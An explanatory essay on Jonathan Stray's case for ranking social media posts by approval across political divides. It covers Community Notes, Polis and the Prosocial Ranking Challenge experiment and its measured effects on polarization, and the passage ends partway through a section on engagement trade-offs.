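# Jonathan Stray's case for ranking social media posts by approval across political divides

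## How ranking by approval across divides works

Jonathan Stray is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former data journalist. Stray proposes that social media platforms reward posts that people on opposing political sides approve of, instead of those that attract the most activity. Stray says the work aims to make human conflict constructive, not to prevent it.

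A social media feed has room for only a small part of what users could see, so software has to choose which posts come first. The large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to click, comment, share or keep watching, as estimated by a model from past behavior. In its simplest form, this method treats a furious comment the same as an appreciative one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensational, moralizing and toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other political side, drew more engagement. The evidence on toxic posts includes a field experiment, which gives stronger grounds for concluding that toxicity itself increases engagement.

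Such posts may feed affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people in the other political camp. This differs from disagreement about policy, since two neighbors can want opposite things on taxes or abortion without thinking worse of each other. Survey researchers often measure affective polarization by asking people to rate their own party and the other one on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then taking the gap between the two ratings. In the United States, that gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, according to Stray and colleagues.

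Bridging-based ranking is any ordering of posts meant to build understanding and trust across a divide. Aviv Ovadya introduced the term and later developed a wider framework around it with Luke Thorburn. The definition specifies a goal but not a method, and social media platforms can pursue that goal in two main ways.

The more common method is diverse approval, which ranks an item high if groups that usually disagree both approve of it. This requires a record of who approves of what, such as likes, votes or ratings, and a way to work out who usually disagrees with whom. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction that Thorburn wrote for the Catalan peace institute ICIP, gives an example from outside social media. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used the method in a series of online dialogues and arrived at five demands to world leaders, each with over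 90% support on both sides.

The alternative is to score the text itself for bridging attributes, such as curiosity or compassion, without asking who approves of it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built classifiers for this by training a language model on human ratings of comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, The New York Times and other forums. A classifier can score a post before anyone has voted on it, but a courteous post that half the country rejects can still score well. Thorburn considers the method less suitable where procedural fairness is critical, because it is not always possible to know why a classifier gave a particular score. Perspective API, the service that supplies Jigsaw's scores, will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

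### Two posts, three scoring rules

Suppose a platform has two political groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group and 30% of the second approve of post A, while 60% of each group approve of post B.

| Scoring rule | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average approval | 65 | 60 | A |
| Approval in the less favorable group | 30 | 60 | B |
| Product of the two approval rates | 0.30 | 0.36 | B |

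Averaging lets enthusiasm on one side offset rejection on the other. It also favors the larger group. If the first group made up 80% of users, post A's average would rise to 86 and post B's would stay at 60. Group size doesn't affect scores under the other two rules.

Those two rules can still rank posts differently. A post C with 90% approval in one group and 50% in the other ranks below B by the lower group's approval (50% against 60%) but above it by the product (0.45 against 0.36), because only the product counts extra support in the friendlier group. Which rule is better depends on how much one-sided support should count, and working systems differ on this.

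### Community Notes

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Users write short notes, other users rate them, and X shows a note publicly only if people with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. The system began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot named Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", according to *The Making of Community Notes* by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues. A one-sided crowd could meet that standard. *Birdwatch*, by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), describes the algorithm that replaced it.

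The algorithm starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each note. A cell is 1 if the user rated the note helpful, 0 if they rated it not helpful, and empty if they never rated it. The current version also records "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. Nearly all cells are empty. In the early Birdwatch data, the average note had 10 ratings, so the software drops notes with fewer than 5 ratings and users who rated fewer than 10 notes.

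The next step is matrix factorization, a standard technique in recommender systems that explains a large table through a few numbers per row and per column. The model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of all users to rate notes helpful, and $i_n$ is the note's general helpfulness. The user's leniency is $i_u$, since some people mark almost everything as helpful. The user's position $f_u$ and the note's position $f_n$ lie on a viewpoint scale with zero in the middle. Their product, the last part of the formula, is positive when both fall on the same side and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The positions come entirely from rating histories, not from stated party affiliations, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together.

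Software then searches for the values that minimize the squared errors between the predicted and real ratings, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty on the intercepts ($\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$) is five times the penalty on the viewpoint positions (0.15 against 0.03). Explaining a note's good ratings by viewpoint therefore tends to add less penalty than explaining them by the note's general helpfulness, $i_n$. As a result, $i_n$ stays low when viewpoint can explain the ratings, and rises only with approval that viewpoint cannot account for.

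In a simplified case without the penalties, $\mu$ is 0.5, all users have average leniency, and one camp is at +1 and the other at −1. If 90 users from the first camp rate a note helpful and 10 from the second rate it unhelpful, the note has 90% approval and would have passed the old rule. But the model fits these ratings perfectly with a viewpoint position of 0.5 and a general helpfulness of zero. If both camps rate a note helpful, the model has to give it a viewpoint position of zero and a general helpfulness of 0.5.

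The last step compares $i_n$ with fixed thresholds. A note at 0.40 or above is "currently rated helpful" and appears under the post. At −0.08 or below, it counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which ran the core part of the open-source code, used the same two thresholds. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also gives 0.4 as the threshold for public display.

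The 2022 version of the algorithm ran the factorization twice. After the first run, it removed users whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and users who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. X has since added models for particular topics and groups of users. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X also requires a note's viewpoint position to lie within 0.5 of the middle.

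An ordinary recommender uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. It shows each user the items that best match that user's viewpoint. Community Notes estimates the match so that it can exclude it from a note's score, which is the same for everyone.

The design depends on which kinds of disagreement the model can represent, because those are the only kinds it can use to identify people who usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues gave each user and note only one viewpoint number, partly because the data were sparse and a second number barely improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found that a second number now cuts the prediction error by about 6%. They read the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided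 users politically, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second dimension but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second dimension would not by itself get the latter published, since their general helpfulness came out low in both versions of the model, but it would show that one side of the second divide finds them helpful.

#### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues, who were Twitter employees, tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users outside the pilot. Respondents saw potentially misleading tweets, and a random subset also saw a note. In the December 2021 round, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, people who saw notes picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes picked by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Twitter also used this round to choose between candidate algorithms,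 which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a new round in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, the reduction was about 26%. But that round included notes that scored too low for public display, so the drop from 41% is hard to interpret.

The notes also appealed more widely than those chosen by the simpler methods. In the December round, the new algorithm raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. A gap remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But the notes' effect on agreement with the tweets did not differ significantly by party.

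Twitter then ran a randomized test during normal use of the site. People who saw notes on tweets were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper by Chuai and colleagues that also found that published notes reduce resharing of the posts they annotate. These studies measured belief in particular claims and the spread of particular posts, but not how readers feel about the other party.

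### Polis

Polis is an open-source consultation tool that several governments have used to gather public input on polarized topics. Participants submit short statements and vote on the statements of others. Polis sorts participants into distinct groups, whereas Community Notes places people along a continuous scale. It applies a matrix factorization to the votes, which gives each participant a position relative to the others, and then clusters participants whose positions are close. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines these groups as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

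Polis can then rank statements by "group-informed consensus". The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the calculation in words. In symbols, with $A_g$ for the number of people in group $g$ who agree with a statement and $V_g$ for the number in that group who voted on it, the score is

$$\prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees, and $\prod$ means the fractions are multiplied. The added 1 and 2 keep small samples from producing extreme scores. A group with no votes counts as one half, and a group with a single vote in favor counts as two thirds instead of 100%. With many votes, the additions hardly matter. If 100 people in each group voted on the two posts in the earlier example, the scores would still be 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B.

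Because the score multiplies the groups' support rates, even a small group can nearly veto a statement. If two large groups support a statement unanimously and a small third group supports it at 5%, the score is about 0.05, while a statement with 75% support in all three groups scores about 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, presents this as protection against a tyranny of the majority. It also acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with how the clustering draws the groups. That seems like a real weakness, because splitting one group in two gives its members two factors in the product, and the formula doesn't determine how finely to split.

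Ranking by diverse approval also tends to raise vague statements, because people agree more easily on platitudes than on precise commitments. Voting rules alone do not fix this. Thorburn's introduction for ICIP cites some of the shared "values" and "visions" from the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues as examples.

### Where platforms use it

Large platforms use this kind of ranking mainly for notes. Besides X, Meta has adopted them for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States in January 2025 and soon began testing notes with X's open-source technology, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Meta's *Community Notes* page states that a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. TikTok and YouTube have also run trials of notes.

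Facebook had earlier tried ranking the comments under posts by diverse approval. The evidence comes from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. In Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), Thorburn and Ovadya report that comments which appealed to a varied audience tended to be better, and that users were far less likely to flag them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence.

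None of this affects the main feed, where ranking matters most for Stray's proposal. Thorburn and Ovadya noted in 2023 that neither Facebook nor X used the method there, and as of mid-2025 no large platform was known to have started. X came closest in June 2025, when it began a small pilot in which selected Community Notes contributors rate ordinary posts that show early signs of broad appeal. X aims to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts "liked by people from different perspectives". X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, Social Media Today reported, but it left open using them later to highlight posts.

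The experiment that Stray led in 2024 and 2025 got around this by using a browser extension to change what people saw. One of its five algorithms applied diverse approval to the main feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit, replacing political posts with ones that both sides were likely to welcome. Stray and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of votes. It scored from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and the lower score decided its priority. The team did not systematically validate the scores, so this part of the experiment tested the model's predictions of approval, which may not match what Republicans and Democrats would have said themselves.

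## Stray's argument and its relation to Ovadya and Thorburn

Stray's case for changing social media ranking starts from peacebuilding, the work of civilians who help hostile groups live together before and after violence. Stray follows peacebuilders who aim to make a conflict more constructive, called conflict transformation, rather than to end it, called conflict resolution. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) set conflict transformation as the goal for recommender systems, the software that selects posts and news for each user.

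Stray argues that democracy needs conflict because it lets people expose injustice, hold the powerful to account and choose between real alternatives. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021), Stray described democracy as a form of conflict transformation, because people vote "instead of hitting each other with sticks". On this view, a platform that pushed everyone toward consensus would do harm even if it succeeded.

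### Constructive and destructive conflict

In August 2023, Stray published *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* with Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook researcher, and Helena Puig Larrauri, a co-founder of the peacebuilding organization Build Up. They call a conflict constructive when opponents fight over issues but still recognize each other's dignity, and destructive when opponents come to see each other as enemies. This matches the distinction between policy disagreement and affective polarization.

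Destructive conflict tends to sustain itself. A dispute over a particular threat grows into resistance against an immoral enemy, each side comes to expect the worst of the other, and people who favor compromise lose influence to those who want a fight. The conflict can outlast its original cause. Because this happens long before any violence, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri consider affective polarization a reasonable place to start measuring and intervening.

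Ovadya and Thorburn don't want platforms to judge which side of a conflict is right. They also reject suppressing all conflict, which they compare to authoritarian pacification, and supporting every side, which they say would let the conflict escalate.

Hendrix raised a common objection with Stray, that worrying about polarization may be a mistake when democracy is eroding and people of color bear much of the harm. Stray largely accepted that description, but replied that a working democracy needs a "just peace", in which people stop fighting and also address the injustices behind the fight. A just protest that makes its opponents angrier is still a hard case for a ranking system.

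### Filter bubbles

Stray told Hendrix that the popular filter bubble explanation for polarization, in which algorithms mostly show people views they already hold, was plausible but seemed to be false. News that algorithms select is about as ideologically diverse as news that people select. In the United States, polarization has grown fastest among older people, who use the internet less, and it has not grown in many other rich countries where social media is popular.

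Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook gave mixed results. In the United States, leaving Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections slightly reduced an index of polarization. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left during a week of genocide remembrance became more polarized, apparently because the people they knew offline were so alike. Stray concluded that social media has some causal effect on polarization, which depends on the setting.

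Showing people more from the other side also seems to help only a little. In one experiment, people subscribed to news sources from the other side for a month, and affective polarization fell by one point, which would undo roughly two years of its growth in the US. Hostile contact can make relations worse. In 2021 Stray therefore suggested that platforms use classifiers to pick out civil arguments from the other side. This is closer to scoring posts for bridging attributes than to ranking them by diverse approval.

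### The argument from incentives

Stray puts more weight on how ranking affects the people who produce content. Engagement-based ranking tends to give divisive posts more reach. Reach brings money to publishers and votes to politicians, so both have a reason to produce more divisive posts, even if they would prefer a calmer tone.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite several accounts of this pressure. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 that the company's most divisive content was spreading furthest, and blamed a change that favored comments and reshares. European politicians complained of a "hate algorithm". Ben Sasse, then a US senator, described celebrities who tried to stop provoking outrage and went back to it when their numbers collapsed.

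The clearest figures come from Facebook, which removed predicted comments and shares from its formula for ranking political content. According to press reports from 2023, anger reactions to such content fell by more than 50%, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. Visits to Facebook fell by only 0.18%. Press reports from 2021 describe a similar change for health content, after which misinformation fell by 12% and negative interactions by 7%.

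This evidence clearly shows that ranking affects how much hostile material circulates. It does not establish whether users came to dislike the other party less, and part of the fall in anger reactions may mean that people saw fewer political posts. For the link to real conflict, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri rely on laboratory studies, in which fear and competition worsen attitudes toward other groups, and on the experience of peacebuilders. In Lebanon, for example, posts blaming Syrian refugees for the country's problems spread as tension between refugees and their neighbors rose. It is hard to tell from such cases how much the posts added to existing tensions.

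The three authors also expect ordinary experiments to miss much of the effect. When some people leave Facebook for a month, publishers and politicians keep writing for everyone who stayed, and friends and relatives pass the messages on to those who left. In South Sudan, hate speech from Facebook reached fighters who had no internet access. I find this reasoning persuasive, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a small experiment that finds no effect would be only weak evidence against it.

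### Why not rely on moderation?

Platforms have mostly responded to violent conflict with content moderation, removing or restricting posts that break their rules. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri think this reaches too little of the speech that can lead to violence. People can stir up fear of a minority with crime reports or talk of protecting children without breaking any rule. Whether such speech leads to violence often depends on local history, which moderators can't assess across millions of posts.

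Moderation also attracts accusations of bias. Moderators make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and if one group loses more posts, its members will see unfairness even if they break the rules more often. So removing posts can add to the grievances behind the conflict. The three authors accept that tougher moderation may be necessary when violence peaks, but they want platforms to act much earlier, through design.

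### Bridging as one of six strategies

They propose six strategies:

1. Give engagement less weight where it rewards divisive content.
2. Collect feedback that separates value from mere attention, for example through surveys or an "informative" button.
3. Make it harder for untrusted accounts to reach large numbers of strangers.
4. Promote bridging content.
5. Show people messages designed to improve relations between groups.
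6. Support peacebuilders who guide conversations on the platform.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri say that the first strategy has the most empirical support. Facebook's change to political ranking is an example of that strategy, because it removed a reward for divisive posts without adding one for posts that both sides like. So the best evidence for Stray's diagnosis is only indirect evidence for bridging. Unlike the first strategy, bridging could give publishers a reason to make constructive content. But bridging needs some of that content to exist already, and nobody knows how much more publishers would make.

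The paper gives three examples of bridging. In the simplest, Facebook surveyed users about which news sites they trusted, and treated a site as trustworthy only if it had broad support. This applies the idea to whole publishers, so individual posts don't need to be scored. Stray and his co-authors consider Community Notes much more sophisticated, and cite Polis as a successful use of bridging in public deliberation.

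Twitter used a ranking score to select Community Notes, but it needed surveys of readers to find out whether the notes worked. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that a platform likewise can't tell from a high bridging score whether a conflict has become more constructive, so they call for separate measures of that, including surveys.

### Stray on Meta's switch to notes

Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agreed that Meta had a political motive for replacing fact-checkers with notes, but argued that the old program had real problems. Accuracy wasn't the main one, since researchers had found that politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the same material much as professional fact-checkers did.

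The program was small and slow, though. In early 2020, US fact-checkers together completed about 10 checks of Facebook content a day. PolitiFact did 54 in January 2020, only nine within 24 hours of the post. Many Republicans also thought fact-checkers were biased. Stray and Sneider cite a study in which fact-checks were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from a political opponent. The two suggest that fact-checking organizations could have kept more trust by visibly hiring conservatives.

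Notes are also slow. Stray and Sneider cited an estimate that a note typically appears 15 hours after the post, after 80% of the retweets, and that notes reduce resharing of misinformation by about 11% overall. But they doubted that professional fact-checkers had been any faster. Former Twitter executives disagreed, saying in Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* that notes take longer to reach viral posts than Meta's fact-checks typically do. One month of PolitiFact's figures isn't enough to settle which is faster, and Stray and Sneider had never seen a direct comparison. They thought that losing professional fact-checkers was bad for a platform, but that well-run notes might do better on trust and scale.

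### How Stray's position developed

The 2021 preprint covered three things a platform could change: which content it allows, how it ranks that content and how it presents it. *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* came out in the journal First Monday in May 2022. In its abstract, Stray calls social media a possible "useful intervention point" even though it doesn't seem to be a primary driver of polarization at the country level. He also suggested that platforms might have to include measures of polarization in the objective function, the formula a recommender tries to maximize.

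By August 2023 Stray was more cautious about this, warning in a paper with Iyer and Puig Larrauri that an imperfect metric is useful only as long as a platform doesn't optimize for it too strongly. But in *Orienting AI Toward Peace*, a set of slides from that November, Stray (2023) still proposed defining the goal, building metrics and then using them in AI systems. The slides listed bridging-based ranking in the last step, next to optimizing for long-term outcomes. They also announced the competition that led to Stray's 2024 experiment.

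Stray gave a plainer account of bridging in *In Democracy, You Can't Avoid Conflicts*, a 2025 episode of the podcast In Reality. Stray said that engagement makes ranking a "popularity contest", which may be fine for music but isn't for news. As alternatives, Stray discussed looking for signs of quality journalism and promoting articles that people with opposing views agree are "pretty good". In Stray's description, readers don't have to accept everything in such an article, but they do have to find their own view fairly presented in it. This is a narrower kind of approval than a like, and a platform that counted likes could easily miss it.

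Stray's recent work extends the same concern to other kinds of AI. It includes a definition of political neutrality for AI systems (February 2025) and GreenEarth, open-source recommender software for the social network Bluesky. In April 2026 Stray published "Conflict Superintelligence", a research agenda for AI that helps de-escalate human conflict, and gave a lecture at Stanford on how AI can make conflict worse or better.

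### Ovadya and Thorburn's wider framework

Ovadya set out the case for bridging-based ranking in a Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and expanded it that May into a report, *Bridging-Based Ranking*. In the report, Ovadya made much the same argument from incentives as Stray, that attention brings money, status and power, so a ranking system helps decide which politicians and journalists succeed.

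Ovadya used this argument against two popular alternatives. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own algorithms may improve what each user sees, but does little to change the rewards for producing divisive content. Ovadya therefore wanted bridging to be the default on platforms, with representative citizens' assemblies to settle disputes about ranking. Ovadya recommended bridging more strongly than Stray, whose 2023 paper presents it as one of six strategies.

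*Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Thorburn, extends the idea beyond social media. They describe ranking as a way of allocating attention, which is scarce. An "attention allocator" predicts the effects of each possible use of people's attention, combines those predictions into a score and selects the use with the highest score. A social media feed does this, as does Polis when it chooses which statements to show, or a human facilitator when deciding who speaks next. Each of these can do more or less bridging.

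A simplified feed shows how this works. Let $E$ be a post's predicted engagement and $B$ its bridging score, both from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the weight on bridging:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)E + wB$$

Suppose a divisive post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for bridging, while a constructive post scores 0.6 and 0.7. The same software ranks the divisive post first if $w$ is below 0.375 and the constructive post first if $w$ is above 0.375.

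Ovadya and Thorburn's wider framework includes precedents beyond social media feeds. YourView, a nonprofit site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave each participant a credibility score that rose when people who disagreed with them supported their comments. Support from credible opponents counted for more. Ovadya and Thorburn also apply the framework to citizens' assemblies, where facilitators help a representative group of people deliberate on a policy.

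The two projects developed together. Ovadya's report cites Stray's 2021 preprint and thanks Stray for feedback. *Bridging Systems* takes from the same preprint both its aim of conflict transformation and Stray's proposal to show users a short feeling thermometer survey and link their answers to posts they had just seen. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri in turn cite Ovadya and Thorburn when they explain bridging. Thorburn had already written several explainers on recommender systems with Stray, and later took part in Stray's experiment.

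They differ more on what should count as evidence of success. Ovadya and Thorburn separate the signals that rank items from the metrics that evaluate a whole system, but they allow a metric to be built from those signals. One example is the average number of times a week that a user takes part in an instance of diverse approval. They acknowledge that a platform could raise this number with puppy videos and leave political debate unchanged. For Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, such a count could never be enough, because it measures what the ranking promoted and not what happened to the conflict.

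Even surveys can mislead a platform that relies on only one. *Bridging Systems* mentions an intervention that reduced animosity toward the other party but increased support for partisan violence. A platform using only a feeling thermometer would have counted it as a success.

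## Whether such ranking reduces polarization

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues announced the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for better ways to rank social media posts. They offered $60,000 in prizes and promised to test up to five winning algorithms on real users. It drew 21 entries, and the judges picked eight finalists. One finalist team, which included Ovadya and Thorburn, proposed a form of diverse approval.

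Three of the five algorithms in the experiment came from the competition. Stray and colleagues chose the other two themselves. Both used classifiers from Jigsaw, which helped fund that part of the work. The five algorithms were:

- Uprank Bridging, which reordered posts and comments by their average score on six bridging attributes, including reasoning, compassion and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did the same but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
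- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that went against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both parties to value.
- Add News, which inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each person's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

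### Design and participants

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent the text of the first posts, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server, which changed the order or selection before the posts appeared. The server returned the control group's posts unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower page can't explain differences between the groups.

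Recruitment cost over $400,000. More than 250,000 people started a screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. The analysis covers the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. A second survey, in the week before the November 5, 2024 election, got 5,700 responses. The final survey, in January 2025, got 3,739, far below the team's upper estimate of 12,000. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison, but they made small effects harder to detect.

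About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the main result.

The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used changed feeds for only three to four months when they took the final survey. The two Jigsaw-based algorithms started on September 6. The other three started about a month later, except on Facebook, where they started on October 21. People assigned to these three had used them for at most a month when they took the pre-election survey, and the paper's estimates combine that survey with the final one.

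### Overall results

The researchers had registered in advance that they would combine all five algorithms and compare them with the control group. They measured affective polarization with an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary).

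On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points, compared with an average gap of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of growth in US polarization. The index result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.02), but the thermometer result narrowly misses it (p ≈ 0.06).

Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own by about the same amount. Both changes lower measured polarization, but Stray wants opponents to recognize each other's dignity, and feeling cooler toward one's own party is less clearly a sign of that.

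Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or news knowledge. They also put short questions in people's feeds each week and found no significant effects on the answers, possibly because few people responded.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. The index was based on whether they said they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline.

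Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten primary outcomes but no correction for multiple testing, and the paper doesn't describe one. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The simplest correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. At that threshold, the fall in polarization would no longer be significant, but the decline in user experience still would be.

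That correction is probably too strict here, since some outcomes are closely related and four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization. All five estimates are in the direction of less polarization, though they aren't fully independent because they share a control group. The result is reasonable evidence of a small effect, but it needs replication.

### Results for each algorithm

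The table gives the separate estimates, with polarization and experience in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level without correction.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Standard error | Reported experience | Minutes per day on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add News | −0.044* | 0.017 | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | 0.017 | −0.016 | +0.48* |
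| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.019 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | 0.019 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | 0.018 | −0.010 | −0.51* |

Neither of the two algorithms with significant effects on polarization ranks posts by approval across groups. Add News was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news, which it didn't measurably do, rather than as a bridging algorithm. The other promotes posts with bridging attributes and demotes hostile posts, and the version that only promotes bridging posts had a smaller effect that wasn't significant.

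Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes the evidence for that simpler version as a single null result, and suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile ones. That may be right, but the results for the two versions don't differ significantly. When the researchers pooled the results, as they had preregistered, polarization fell by 0.029 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance.

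Diverse Approval is the closest to what Stray proposes. It scored each post by the lower of the two parties' predicted ratings, so a post with a predicted 3 from both parties could appear, but one with a 5 from one party and a 2 from the other was excluded. All users shared the same pool of posts, which came mainly from news outlets with little political slant, civil society organizations, governors and members of Congress.

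Diverse Approval's estimated effect on polarization was −0.011 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.046 to +0.024, so it may have worked as well as Add News or not at all. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, his announcement of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, Stray acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the algorithms apart. The results therefore don't show that Diverse Approval was the least effective algorithm, or that adding news works better than bridging.

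The test also provides little evidence about diverse approval based on real votes, because it relied on a language model's largely unvalidated ratings. Because everyone drew on the same pool, people may have seen generic posts instead of ones about their own interests.

In AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), Stray writes that the experiment showed "bridging feeds measurably reduce affective polarization". This seems too strong, because the pooled result supports the looser claim that a mix of changes designed to improve feeds can reduce polarization slightly.

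### Comparison with other experiments

In the most similar earlier experiment, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also used a browser extension, which changed feeds on X for ten days. Demoting hostile political posts improved feelings by 2.1 points on the thermometer. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the study had 1,256 participants, and hostility rose when the researchers amplified such posts instead. Finding effects in both directions strengthens the evidence that ranking was the cause. The Decoder describes the outcome as feelings toward the opposing party, whereas Stray's 1.5 points are a change in the gap between the parties, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

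Levy's 2021 experiment with news subscriptions reduced polarization by 0.96 points. These two studies fit the pattern in Stray's results quite well. Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile content, as "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did, and Levy added news from other perspectives, somewhat as "Add News" did. Neither study tested ranking by diverse approval.

Several studies run with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarization. They gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. Stray thinks the different algorithms explain the different results. This is plausible, since none of those changes selected posts for their tone or their appeal to both sides. But an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is also small enough that one study could find it and another miss it by chance.

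Other interventions have larger immediate effects. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which found an average improvement of 5.4 points on the feeling thermometer. Most of those interventions were one-time experiences, such as watching an ad or talking to someone, and their effects tend to wear off. An algorithm can keep running for every user of a platform, so its smaller effect might still matter more.

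Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the experiment doesn't establish either claim. The team didn't survey people again after the extension was gone, and it combined the two follow-up surveys, so the results don't show whether the effect was growing or fading.

### Effects at platform scale

Stray expects larger effects if a platform introduced such ranking for everyone. His first reason is that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while about half reported more than 90 minutes a day on social media overall, so most of what they saw was probably unchanged. This is a good reason to expect larger effects from a full rollout, although they may not grow in proportion to exposure. The decline in user experience could also grow.

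Network effects are another possibility. If people become less polarized, they may share less divisive material, which would affect their friends. The experiment couldn't measure the effect on friends, because most of the participants' friends still had ordinary feeds. But it could test whether participants with changed feeds posted less hostile material themselves. The team collected 1.2 million of the participants' posts and comments and plans to report on their toxicity in a companion study.

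Stray and colleagues say the largest effect could come from journalists, politicians and other creators adapting to what the ranking rewards. Clementson (2026) makes a similar case about misinformation in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. The experiment's few thousand participants were far too small an audience to make creators adapt, so it couldn't show how large this effect would be, or whether creators would write more constructively or just learn to score well.

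Results from mostly text-based feeds may also be less relevant to what platforms now show. The extension didn't rerank photos and videos without captions. According to Meta figures cited in Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), people spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends or accounts they follow. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. A ranking system could score a video from its transcript or images, but Stray's experiment didn't test this.

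The effects would plausibly be larger at scale, and the argument about phones is the strongest reason to think so, but we can't tell from this reasoning how much larger they would be.

### The trade-off with engagement

Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are about −7%, −11% and +11% of average use in the browser.

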